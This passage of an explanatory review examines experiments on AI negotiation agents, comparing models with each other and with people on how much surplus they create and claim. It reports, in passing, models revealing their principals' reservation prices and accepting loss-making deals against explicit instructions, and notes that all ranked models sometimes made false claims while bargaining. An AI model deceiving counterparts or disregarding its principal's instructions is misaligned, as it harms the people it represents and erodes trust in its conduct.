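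Other losses do come from self-interest. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which some agents were instructed to act for the group and others for themselves. In a game where members contribute to avert a shared loss, the group's welfare fell as the proportion of group-minded agents fell, and the drop was greater in larger groups. When the more successful instructions could spread, selfish ones came to dominate groups of 64 in every game, with poor results for everyone.

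Both causes are therefore plausible in *Worse Together*. A clearer test would give the separate agents one shared goal but leave each with only its own user's information. If they still did worse than the coordinator, conflicting interests could not be the cause.

Even if a shared agent is better in the simulation, a buyer and a car dealer may not be able to use one. The simulated users presumably do not try to mislead the shared agent, but a real buyer and dealer would have reasons to misstate their limits to it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also applies to a shared agent.

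### Patience and Rubinstein's prediction

Agents still have to divide whatever value they find. Rubinstein's model predicts that the more patient side gets the larger share. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model now several generations old. In one version of the experiment, the buyer's and seller's agents knew each other's limits. Rubinstein's formula then implies that the seller's share of the surplus depends only on the two discount factors. If the seller's cost rises from $200 to $600 while the buyer's value stays at $1,000, the price should rise too, leaving the seller with the same fraction of a smaller surplus.

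The agents' prices roughly followed this pattern, and the seller benefited from making the first offer, as the theory predicts. The researchers also replaced the instruction to be patient with a description of a busy agent that wants to close quickly, "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price". These changes shifted prices and lowered the agents' estimated discount factors.

This is not a strict test of the theory. An agent that ignored delay and always aimed for 55% of the surplus would also produce a constant share. The description of the busy seller is close to an instruction to accept less money. The researchers also estimated the discount factors from the agreed prices, so the size of the seller's share could not contradict the theory.

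Liang and Xu's game is a harder test because they told both agents the discount factors in advance. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13% of the surplus, but the models playing the buyer got 40.2%. When the buyer was much more patient, the equilibrium share was about 91% and the models got 70.9%. The more patient side got the larger share, as predicted, but the splits were much closer to even than in the equilibrium. This might reflect a habit of fairness or an inability to work out how far to press an advantage. GPT-5.2's written reasoning did refer to fair splits.

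A principal can misstate its patience when prompting an agent. Liang and Xu calculated what patient principals would earn if the prompt gave a false discount factor that the other agent could also see. For sellers, the true discount factor was the best on average with all nine models. With five of the nine models, buyers earned more when the prompt understated their patience. Under Rubinstein's theory, a buyer has no reason to look impatient, but these agents may have gained by settling before delay reduced the surplus.

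Deng and colleagues also ran negotiations in which each agent knew only its own limit. The agents traded about 92% of the time, and the price typically differed from the midpoint of the bargaining zone by no more than 9% of the zone's width. The researchers compare this trade rate with a ceiling of around 74% from a related model of bargaining with private information. The result doesn't refute that model, because the settings differ and the model describes bargainers who exploit every advantage. Two agents that move towards the midpoint instead can complete more deals.

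### Deals that close on poor terms

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests how well an agent represents a user whose interests oppose those of the other side. The agent either buys a product for the user or arranges a meeting with another agent whose preferences over time slots are the exact reverse of the user's. Neither task has a trade to discover, so the benchmark measures only value claiming. Scores run from 0 for the opponent's ideal deal to 1 for the user's.

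Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the user's agent. The opponent was always Gemini 3 Flash, which made the first proposal. Almost all the negotiations ended in agreement, but the scores for purchases clustered near zero, which means the agents paid close to the highest price their users would accept. They did better in scheduling, but still scored below the midpoint on average.

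Carelessness explains only some of this. Microsoft compared each agent's moves with those of a simple, sensible negotiator who gathers information, opens with a favourable offer and concedes only when no better options remain. GPT-4.1 followed a poor procedure and got a poor result in 95% of purchases. The other three models mostly followed a reasonable procedure but still got a poor price about 90% of the time. Explicit instructions to push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in scheduling, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

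A difference in strength does not explain it either, since Gemini 3 Flash did badly as a buyer against a seller running on the same model. The set-up may be more important. The seller's opening price was always above the buyer's limit, so the buyer first had to bring the price down to a level it could accept, and may have stopped soon after. Deng and colleagues noticed in early versions of their experiment that agents sometimes treated their limit as a target, and they rewrote the prompt to prevent this. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, where Gemini 3 Flash also played both sides, the buyer got 51% of the surplus. The same model can win half the surplus in one game and almost none in another, so its share in a single benchmark is weak evidence of how well it bargains in general.

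Microsoft also reports that agents in an earlier simulated market accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. An agent that does this wastes its ability to contact many sellers.

### When one side has the stronger model

Differences in agent strength matter in some settings. In the simulated consumer market of *The Automated but Risky Game*, agents haggled over price alone. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. On a $1,000 purchase, 2% is $20, which is a fifth of the surplus if the bargaining zone is $100 wide. For a seller with a thin margin, losing the same $20 could take much of the profit. An agent that ignores its budget can cost its principal far more, as with the $900 iPhone.

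In a negotiation over price alone, a stronger model can do little except take from a weaker one or complete worthwhile sales that would otherwise fail. Results from such negotiations therefore don't establish that stronger models merely take from weaker ones in general. Head-to-head play, which Zhu and colleagues also use to rank models in PieArena, can show whether stronger models enlarge the surplus, but only in cases where the surplus can grow.

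In Liang and Xu's game, the agents can choose a better or worse quantity. Liang and Xu tested GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. When both sides used GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 41.9% of the surplus. Upgrading only the seller to GPT-5.2 reduced the buyer's share to 35.2%. Upgrading the buyer too raised its share to only 37.9%.

The total surplus changed less than its division. Pairs of GPT-5.2 captured 98.2% of the attainable surplus, mixed pairs 96.8%, and pairs of GPT-5-mini about 94%, a figure implied by the averages that Liang and Xu report. By a rough calculation from these numbers, the seller gained about 8% of the attainable surplus from upgrading its model, with around 5 points coming from the buyer and 3 from a better contract. This split is uncertain because the difference in efficiency between mixed and same-model pairs could be due to chance.

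Stronger models create more value where weaker ones make serious mistakes. The flagship models in the study captured 98.9% of the surplus on average, compared with 91.0% for the lowest tier. Two older models account for most of that gap, GPT-4o-mini with 84.6% and Qwen2.5-14B with 89.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in that tier, reached 98.7%. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations also ended in a loss for one side 36.2% of the time, although the prompt told both agents to refuse such contracts. This never happened when flagship models negotiated with copies of themselves, and it happened only three times in 1,440 negotiations between different developers' flagships, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Models that avoid these errors already capture nearly all the surplus in this game, so extra skill mostly affects how the two sides divide it.

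Agents have more room for improvement on AgenticPay, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview captured 54% of the attainable surplus and Qwen3-VL-32B captured 35%, with failed and harmful deals counted as zero. But each model negotiated with itself, so these figures don't show what a weaker agent's principal would get against a stronger opponent. A stronger opponent would leave the principal better off only if the total surplus grew faster than the principal's share shrank. For example, if upgrading the opponent raised the total from 91% to 98.9% of what was attainable, a principal who had been getting half would break even with a share of 46%.

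Model strength also predicts the outcome of any single negotiation poorly. In Liang and Xu's data, the model's tier, the level of demand, the order of offers and the discount factors together explain only about 7% of the variation in efficiency and 15% of the variation in the buyer's share.

Liang and Xu had the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other, each as both buyer and seller. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in these negotiations and in negotiations between copies of the same model.

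| Seller's model | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini 3 Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest of the three models at selling, whichever model was buying. As a buyer, it won the largest share of the surplus against every seller, though sometimes only narrowly. A model's results as a buyer may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will sell. When selling, Qwen3-Max tended to respond passively and add a modest margin to its costs, while Gemini opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. The pattern largely held when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't fully explain it. Liang and Xu can't say which part of the models' training produced these differences.

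## Experiments that compare AI negotiators with people

A model that takes most of the surplus when negotiating with another model might take a smaller or larger share when negotiating with a person. Researchers have compared models with people in several ways, which answer different questions.

Some experiments have people bargain with each other and models bargain with copies of themselves, then compare how much value each kind of pair creates. These experiments can show that two agents find better terms than two people do, but not which would do better if an agent bargained with a person. Other experiments put a person and a model on opposite sides of the same deal and observe how they divide it. A 60–40 split may still come from the role rather than the player, because buyers might do better than sellers in that deal whoever plays them. In a replay, people and models play the same game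 from the same starting positions, usually in separate groups. This stops a lucky draw from favouring people or models, but it reveals little about a market in which they bargain with each other.

### Two students or two copies of a model

The people in PieArena were students at the end of negotiation courses at an elite American business school. In one exercise, 23 pairs negotiated the start date, division, city, monthly salary, signing bonus and housing allowance for a short-term consulting job. Some assignments are worth much more to the firm than others, and one of the start dates lets the candidate keep a planned trip, so both sides can gain by trading these terms against pay. Zhu and colleagues found that the students captured an average of 87.4% of the attainable surplus, or about $62,500 out of roughly $71,500.

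The researchers then had 13 models play both sides of the same case, 20 times each. In negotiations that reached a valid agreement, GPT-5 averaged 96.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and Grok 4 94.3%, all significantly above the students. GPT-5's lead is worth about $6,000 per deal to the two sides combined. Four more models, including GPT-5.2 at 92.4%, did not differ significantly from the students. The other six, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.4%, did significantly worse.

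Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the most capable models of its time, but its results were mediocre, so general ability doesn't guarantee good trades. Its results also varied very little between runs, which suggests that its copies kept settling on much the same package.

Negotiating with a copy of itself may also be unusually easy for an AI agent. Two instances of GPT-5 probably interpret a hint in the same way and expect the same kind of compromise. Two students don't have this advantage, nor does an agent negotiating with another developer's model.

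### What planning notes added

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with scaffolding that had each agent write private planning notes. In completed deals, the weaker models improved a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80.0% to 90.3%, and Grok 3 from 85.4% to 96.2%. None of the 13 models was still significantly worse than the students, and five were significantly better. The strongest models hardly changed, but GPT-5 had only four percentage points left to gain.

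These averages leave out negotiations that failed. A run counted as a valid agreement only if both agents recorded identical terms and respected the limits of the case, such as the cap on the bonus. With scaffolding, the number of valid agreements fell from 240 to 222 out of 260. The table shows how the averages for some of the models change if each failure counts as zero, which is how Zhu and colleagues define the surplus of a failed run. The numbers in brackets are valid agreements out of 20.

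| Model | Completed deals, no scaffolding | All 20 attempts, no scaffolding | Completed deals, scaffolding | All 20 attempts, scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% (19) | 91% | 97.0% (19) | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% (20) | 95% | 94.8% (18) | 85% |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% (18) | 85% | 94.1% (18) | 85% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% (19) | 81% | 96.2% (15) | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% (18) | 72% | 89.5% (16) | 72% |
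| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% (19) | 76% | 90.3% (20) | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% (20) | 75% | 86.0% (12) | 52% |

Among completed deals, scaffolding raised the average across all 13 models from 86% to 92%. Among all attempts, the average was 79% without scaffolding and 78% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on both measures, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals but completed far fewer.

Counting every failure as zero is probably too harsh. If a firm and a candidate found that their written terms didn't match, they would usually talk again, but the experiment ended there. A principal would still care about the failures, though, and scaffolding brings weak models up to human level only in the deals they complete.

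Scaffolding may also overload weaker models. When different models negotiated over several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated its own final score 80.0% of the time without scaffolding and 56.8% with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added notes are too much on top of long instructions and a long conversation. GPT-5.2 made no such errors with or without scaffolding.

### Students against GPT-5

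PieArena's direct contests all used GPT-5. In the simpler one, a student sold a small apartment property to GPT-5. They negotiated only the price, and any price in the bargaining zone gave a total surplus of $200,000. They reached a deal in 82 of 89 sessions. For their main analysis, Zhu and colleagues selected 68 of these deals so that each side spoke first in half of them and GPT-5 used scaffolding in half. GPT-5 got an average of $120,551, or 60.3% of the surplus, and the students got $79,449.

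GPT-5 won 58.1% without scaffolding and 62.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It beat the students significantly in both conditions, so its advantage doesn't depend on the planning notes.

GPT-5's apparent advantage may come from its role, because it was the buyer in every negotiation. The researchers did not have pairs of students negotiate this sale, so we don't know how much a student buyer would have won. If student buyers also tend to get 60%, GPT-5 has no advantage. A fairer test would have students and GPT-5 swap roles.

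The researchers did swap roles in the harder contest, a seven-issue negotiation over a job offer for a senior marketing position. GPT-5 always used scaffolding. The students did the task as a take-home assignment, just after being coached on negotiations with several issues. In 40 deals balanced by role and by who spoke first, the students won 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly more than half (95% confidence interval 44.5% to 62.9%). The data are therefore about as consistent with a clear win for the students as with a tie, and a modest win for GPT-5 is also possible.

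The role seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the player was a student or GPT-5. Students who played the recruiter averaged 33,675 points and those who played the candidate 23,100, a gap of more than 10,000 points. Students and GPT-5 differed by about 5,700 points on average. Neither gap is statistically significant, but the larger one is a reason for caution about the property sale, where the roles never changed.

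The two contests differed in coaching, setting and roles as well as complexity, so complexity may not explain why people held their own in the complicated negotiation and lost in the simple one. Students at home could also have asked another language model for help. Of the 64 students who described their experience before the property sale, only four had negotiated frequently or professionally.

### How the models ranked against each other

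GPT-5 took about as much of the surplus from the students as it did from other models. To rank the 13 models, Zhu and colleagues had each one play every other model six times in each role, in three cases. Only one case was about price alone, with a homeowner and a contractor haggling over the clearing of storm debris. In that case, GPT-5 took 63.1% of the surplus without scaffolding and 60.3% when both sides used it. These shares are close to the 58.1% and 62.4% it took from students, though the cases are different.

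The other two cases were the seven-issue job offer and a licence for a health-related compound. In the licence negotiation, the inventor is more optimistic than the firm that regulators will approve the compound, so both sides can gain from a smaller upfront payment and a larger bonus that the firm pays only after approval. For example, using invented numbers, if the inventor puts the chance of approval at 80% and the firm puts it at 20%, the inventor would expect to receive $8 million on average from a $10 million bonus, while the firm would expect to pay only $2 million.

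The ranking method resembles a chess rating, but it uses the share of the surplus instead of a win or loss. Each model i has a skill θᵢ, and its expected share against model j is

1 / (1 + e^−η), where η = θᵢ − θⱼ + (effect of speaking first) + (effect of the role).

If the other effects cancel out, a model whose skill is 0.4 higher than its opponent's should win about 60% of the surplus. The researchers estimate all the skills together, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the ranking, as it can with ordinary chess ratings. The method also corrects for some roles being easier to play, which wasn't done in the property sale with the students.

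GPT-5 came first overall. Without scaffolding, it won 58.2% of the surplus on average across the three cases, compared with 40.3% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which came last. All the models sometimes made false claims, and these shares include whatever they gained by doing so.

The overall ranking hides large differences between cases. Claude Opus 4.5 won 58.9% of the surplus in the two cases with several issues, more than any other model, but only 44.7% when haggling over price. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini showed the opposite pattern, winning 36.5% in the cases with several issues and 51.3% when haggling over price. A firm that chose an agent by its overall rank could easily pick the wrong one for its own negotiations.

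Claude's results also show that creating value and claiming it are separate skills. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 created less value when negotiating the consulting job than two students did, but Claude won the largest share of value against other models in the multi-issue cases.

When all the agents used scaffolding, ERNIE 4.5 rose from 42.4% to 53.1% in those cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58.9% to 50.8%. Every opponent had the same help, so a model's result could fall just because it benefited less than the others. Claude's drop therefore doesn't mean that scaffolding made it a worse negotiator.

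### The same chips for people and machines

Direct contests make it hard to separate a player's skill from the advantages of the role. Qian and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, avoided this by having people and programs replay the same games.

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If a player who values blue chips at $0.20 trades one for a green chip from a player who values them at $0.90, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. The players take turns proposing a trade, such as five blue chips for four green ones. The other two accept or reject it, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals.

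The researchers recruited 216 people online, who played 144 games with two, three or four colours. Participants kept the money they gained by trading in one randomly chosen game, which gave them a reason to bargain well. Separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and statistical agents then played from the same starting positions. The statistical agents assign probabilities to the other players' values, update them after each acceptance or rejection, and propose the trade with the highest expected profit. The table shows how much of the attainable surplus each population captured.

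| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Statistical agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o were not statistically significant. The statistical agents did best, but Qian and colleagues wrote them for this game and doubt that the agents' approach would work in real negotiations, where trust and repeated dealings matter.

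People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. In the three-colour game, people typically offered as many chips as they requested, and the proposer of a successful trade gained $1.21 on average. In successful trades, GPT-4o gave about 1.8 chips for each one it received and gained $0.44. The statistical agents asked for slightly more chips than they offered and gained $3.17, although the other players often rejected their proposals.

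A one-for-one swap of chips can be worth a lot to one player and almost nothing to the other, so the people's offers didn't necessarily divide the surplus equally, even though Qian and colleagues describe them as fair. People may have chosen such swaps because they are easy to calculate. Their reported mental effort did not rise significantly with the number of colours, which is consistent with their using a simple rule of thumb.

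The language models sometimes proposed trades that lost them money, despite instructions to propose only profitable ones. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of $0.31 on its successful proposals. Such trades could still add to the group's total because the trading partner gained from them.

GPT-4o also traded too early. In one game the researchers use to illustrate this kind of mistake, a player trades nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn, another player offers ten blue chips for ten red ones. That trade would have earned the first player $2.00, but they have only one red chip left.

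People never traded with models in this experiment. Three copies of a generous trader could do well together because each receives about as many generous offers as it makes. GPT-4o would probably have done worse in a group with the statistical agents, or with people who had noticed its habits. Its 62% therefore measures how a group of GPT-4o agents performs and doesn't predict what one of them would earn for a principal. Qian and colleagues suspect that the models concede so readily because they were trained on cooperative conversations, but their experiment doesn't test this.

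### A house sale between small models

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less favourable verdict on models, comparing people with four OpenAI models on the sale of a house. The asking price is $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000, the seller would accept $225,000, and neither knows the other's limit. The human results come from a 2023 experiment. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times, both in free conversation and with numbers only.

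In both formats, the median price among people was $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining zone. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at the seller's reservation price of $225,000, so the seller gained nothing. With conversation, the median was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. The models were weaker as sellers, and several revealed their reservation price early in that role, although their instructions forbade it.

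Shah and colleagues conclude that models "systematically anchor at extremes" of the bargaining zone, while people anchor near the middle. It isn't entirely clear what this means. To describe how offers change over a negotiation, they fit the curve

y = d + b·tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve starts flat, moves quickly for a while and flattens out again. Its centre is d, its total movement is 2b, and a sets the speed. They call d the anchor and in one place define it as the opening offer. But with free conversation, the human buyers' anchor was $230,500 and the sellers' was $229,500. If these had been opening offers, the buyer would have started above the seller's price and there would have been nothing to haggle over. The human anchors are more plausibly the middle of the offers people made, which says little about how extreme their first offers were.

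The curve also has four parameters, but a typical negotiation lasted only five or six turns, so very different curves can fit the same offers equally well. The final prices are better evidence because they don't depend on curve fitting.

To test whether models use bargaining power, Shah and colleagues also rewrote the prompts so that one or both sides had a better or worse outside option and more or less time pressure. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was strong. o4-mini sold for $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the buyer was, the opposite of what one would expect.

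Prompt changes that didn't alter either side's limit sometimes affected the price more than changes in bargaining power did. When the prompts described the house and recent sales nearby, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was between $230,000 and $233,800 in all six combinations of bargaining power. Without this information, it was $225,000 in all six. The human prices come from the original scenario, so they don't show how well people would have adapted to the same changes.

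### Why the findings differ

The most important difference is in the models tested. Shah and colleagues write that negotiating ability "does not improve with better models", but all four of their models are small and cheap, so their data can't support a conclusion about GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

Most of the disagreement among the three studies disappears when they are compared on roughly the same model. One model, o4-mini, appears in all three and did poorly against the human benchmark each time. In PieArena's consulting job, two copies of it captured 78.0% of the surplus, significantly less than the students did. In the house sale, o4-mini sellers typically got 13% of the surplus, while human sellers got half. In the chip game, Qian and colleagues found that it mostly swapped one chip for one other chip and created less surplus than people or GPT-4o.

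A newer model isn't always a better negotiator. o4-mini is newer than GPT-4o but did worse in the chip game, presumably because it is smaller. In PieArena, some models bargained much better than others, but GPT-5.2 won 50.2% of the surplus against other models, while the older GPT-5 won 58.2%.

The studies also measure different things. In the house sale, the surplus is $10,000 at any price between the two limits, so people who agree on $230,000 only divide it more evenly than models that agree on $225,000, a better price for the buyer. In PieArena's consulting job, the students reached deals that left some of the available value unclaimed by either side. A model can therefore look worse than people in the house sale and better than people in the consulting job without any contradiction.

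The people in these experiments had different levels of negotiation training. PieArena used students who had just finished a negotiation course, while the chip game used members of the public with no special training. GPT-4o's tie with the public is a weaker result than GPT-5's lead over the students, and neither shows that AI can beat professional buyers or diplomats. GPT-5 is the most recent model that faced people directly in these experiments, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

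### The same limited time

None of these studies gave people and models the same number of minutes and let them exchange as many offers as they could. They therefore don't test the claim, often made by supporters of AI negotiators, that AI would reach better deals than people in the same limited time. The studies limited or counted turns instead. PieArena allowed up to six rounds of messages when students faced GPT-5, and the chip game allowed nine proposals. In the house sale, people took between five and six turns on average, and the models took between 4.8 and 6.2.

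A limit on turns removes the main benefit of an agent's speed. GPT-5 can write a reply in seconds, but in PieArena it still had to wait for the student and then use one of its six rounds. The results therefore support only the claim that, with the same number of turns, two copies of the best models found more value than two business students, while weaker models found less or about the same.

If an agent bargains only as well as its principal, its speed mainly saves the principal's time. In Qian and colleagues' chip game, people played two games in a 30-minute session that also included instructions and a survey, so a game took less than 15 minutes on average. Participants earned an average of $8.24 from trading. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o's groups captured 62% of the surplus and people captured 59%, a difference that would add about 40 cents to those earnings if it were real. If a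 person's time is worth $20 an hour, saving 15 minutes is worth $5, more than ten times the 40 cents from better bargaining.

For large deals, the price matters more than the time saved. In the property sale, GPT-5 won about $20,000 more than an even split of the surplus would have given it, and few people would give up that much to save 15 minutes. An owner selling a building should choose the better negotiator even if it takes hours, whereas someone selling a used lamp might accept a slightly worse price to avoid haggling.

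Speed could also improve the deal if the agent used it to approach more sellers. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a bike, and the lowest prices sellers would accept are equally likely to be anywhere between $30 and $80. The buyer and the agent bargain equally well, and each always splits the surplus evenly with the seller. A buyer who has time to negotiate with only one seller gains $12.50 on average. If the agent can negotiate with ten sellers in that time and buy from the one with the lowest limit, that limit averages about $34.50 and the buyer's average gain rises to almost $23.

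This calculation assumes that sellers reply as quickly as the agent does and that other buyers' agents aren't trying to buy the same bikes. The experiments can't test the calculation, because they never gave an agent more potential partners than a person had. A proper test would give the agent and the person the same ten minutes and the same list of sellers, and include the time the person needs to tell the agent what they want.

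## Experiments in which people choose and instruct a delegate

In the experiments so far, researchers decided that an agent would negotiate and told it exactly what to aim for. Someone selling a car has to do both themselves. They may prefer to haggle in person, or let the agent make only some of the offers. If they do delegate, two people with the same goal may explain it to the agent very differently. A capable agent may therefore do little for the people who could use it.

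Two experiments examine these problems separately. In one, people decided on every turn whether to use an agent whose instructions the researchers had written. In the other, every participant had an agent and wrote its instructions.

### An advisor, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 online participants in the three-player chip game of Qian and colleagues, this time always with four colours of chip. As before, the players value the chips differently and take turns proposing trades, which the other two can accept or reject. Each player makes three proposals per game.

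Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each. The *advisor* recommended a move, which the player could submit, change or ignore. The *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. The *delegate* made the move itself and explained it, and the player couldn't veto it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could always move without help, and nobody could see whether the others had used any.

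Participants received $10 for just under an hour, plus a bonus equal to their average trading gain over the three games. The bonus averaged $4.50. The table's figures for people without help come from Qian and colleagues' earlier experiment, except in the last column, which shows how many of the new participants would choose each option if they played again.

| Help available | Share of attainable surplus | Players who used it for at least one proposal | Proposals made with it | Responses made with it | Players who preferred it |
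|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | – | – | – | 21% |
| Advisor | 54% | 72% | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 62% | 43% | 27% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 65% | 49% | 26% | 19% |

Groups with access to the delegate did best, capturing 8.4 percentage points more of the surplus than those without help. If the delegate had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers tested three kinds of help, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance, and their correction for this raises the figure to 10%. The evidence that the delegate helped is therefore suggestive, and there is hardly any evidence that the advisor or the coach did.

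Practice may explain part of the lead over people without help. The new groups played three games each, while the earlier groups played only two. The new groups also did somewhat better in their last game (61%) than in their first (56%). Practice is unlikely to explain the differences between the three kinds of help, because their order was random.

### Why people preferred the advisor

Participants preferred the advisor to the delegate by more than two to one. Many of those who preferred the advisor said it improved their play, and many also wanted to keep the final decision. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." People who chose the delegate mostly valued having less to think about.

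Those who wanted no help often said they didn't trust AI. Before the games, they rated their own ability to play well at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.0 to 4.3 for the other participants, so overconfidence doesn't seem to be why they wanted no help. They also found the games less tiring than the others did.

Participants had little chance to discover which kind of help earned them the most. The instructions deliberately didn't mention how well the AI played, and each person played only one game with each kind of help. The difference was also small. Judging by the number and value of the trades, players gained an average of about 70 cents more per game with the delegate than with the advisor. Because the bonus was an average over three games, that added less than 25 cents to their pay. Giving that up to make one's own decisions isn't obviously a mistake.

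They may have given up less than that, because the 62% is an average across all groups with access to the delegate, and about a third of the players in those groups never let it make a proposal.

### Where the extra value came from

Zhu and colleagues argue that the delegate did best because it stopped people from interfering with good proposals. Some of their evidence fits this explanation. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged, while players changed 29% of the proposals they requested from the advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only about 30% of players changed an offer, and players deciding whether to accept a trade kept their original choice 96% of the time.

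Every game has exactly nine proposals, so the delegate could not have made more, but it could have made better ones or ones that other players accepted more often. The table compares proposals made with and without help. The last column multiplies the acceptance rate by the average joint gain, so rejected proposals count as zero.

| Game and proposer | Proposals accepted | Joint gain per accepted trade | Joint gain per proposal |
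|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor game, with help | 40% | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Advisor game, by hand | 50% | $2.68 | $1.33 |
| Coach game, with help | 53% | $2.90 | $1.53 |
| Coach game, by hand | 50% | $2.75 | $1.36 |
| Delegate game, by the delegate | 46% | $3.29 | $1.51 |
| Delegate game, by hand | 51% | $3.11 | $1.58 |

(Zhu and colleagues describe these acceptance rates as those of players responding to offers with or without help. But the underlying counts add up to the 729 proposals in each kind of game and reproduce the number of accepted trades by type of proposer, so they appear to describe what happened to the proposals.)

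The delegate proposed valuable trades, but other players rejected more than half of them. Counting those rejections, its proposals were worth slightly less than those people made by hand in the same games, and about as much as those made with the coach. Steadier acceptance doesn't explain the delegate's advantage either, since the coach games had the highest acceptance rate overall. The whole advantage over the coach games comes from proposals that people made themselves.

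People made better proposals by hand when a delegate was available. They may have kept the turns on which they saw an obviously good trade and given the difficult ones to the delegate. If so, the table understates what the delegate contributed. They may also have copied the delegate's larger trades, though similar offers appeared in the advisor games without the same effect.

### Gains for people who did not delegate

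Players can benefit from other players' delegates without using one themselves. Suppose one player values red chips at $0.20 and blue chips at $0.80, and another values them the other way round. Each gains $1.80 if they swap three red for three blue, and $4.80 if they swap eight for eight. People tend to propose small swaps. Offers made with AI help were larger, averaging 12 to 13 chips compared with about 10 without it. A player who never delegates can still accept a larger swap that another player's delegate proposes.

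The results are consistent with this. In the delegate games, players who made all their proposals by hand captured 21.8% of the attainable surplus each, compared with 20.1% for players who used the delegate and 17.9% for players in the earlier experiment without AI. This is some evidence against the worry that delegates would enrich their users at other people's expense, although it doesn't show how the two sides divided the gains in individual trades.

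The comparison with the earlier experiment falls just short of statistical significance, even before correcting for multiple tests. Zhu and colleagues also point out that players chose whether to delegate, so good bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves. They think this is likely because the advisor games had just as many valuable AI-assisted trades, yet players who ignored the advisor gained nothing from them. If delegates' offers were helping everyone, people might also earn more when the other players delegated more often. The estimated effect is positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

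The same problem affects estimates of how delegating affects the person who delegates. Access to the delegate raised the average player's share by 2.8 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues divide this by the proportion of players who used the delegate for proposals, which gives 4.3 points. That would be the effect of delegating only if the players who didn't use it for proposals had gained nothing, and they acknowledge that the figure includes benefits from other players' delegates. A cleaner experiment would choose at random who had to delegate.

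### One car and many sets of instructions

In the chip game, the software gave each agent its player's exact chip values and a strategy the researchers had written. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra left the strategy to the participants. Each person wrote one set of instructions for buying a used Toyota Camry and another for selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a sale between them created a surplus of $4,000.

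The researchers asked for a playbook that would work in many situations and showed participants examples of good and bad instructions. People could test their agents in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting a final version. Their bonus was their average surplus in the two roles, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the surplus evenly would earn $2. Other participants negotiated the same sale with each other in real time, each as either buyer or seller.

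Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, and possibly more. Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste or budget shouldn't explain this variation. Agents that simply worked out the best way to reach that goal should have varied less than people. One likely reason they didn't is that people often split the difference by default, while an agent may not do so unless instructed to. This can't be true of all agents, since Gemini models bargaining over price in an earlier simulation usually settled near the midpoint.

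Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so some of this variation could be chance. To check, Imas and colleagues matched each agent with many counterparts. If two agents get very different average results against the same counterparts, neither luck nor weak opponents can easily explain the gap. The results differed systematically depending on who wrote the agent's instructions.

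Personal characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation. *Embeddings* of the instructions (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) accounted for 63%. That figure may be too high, because embeddings contain many numbers and can fit some differences by chance. Even so, the gap suggests that what people wrote mattered much more than any trait the researchers measured.

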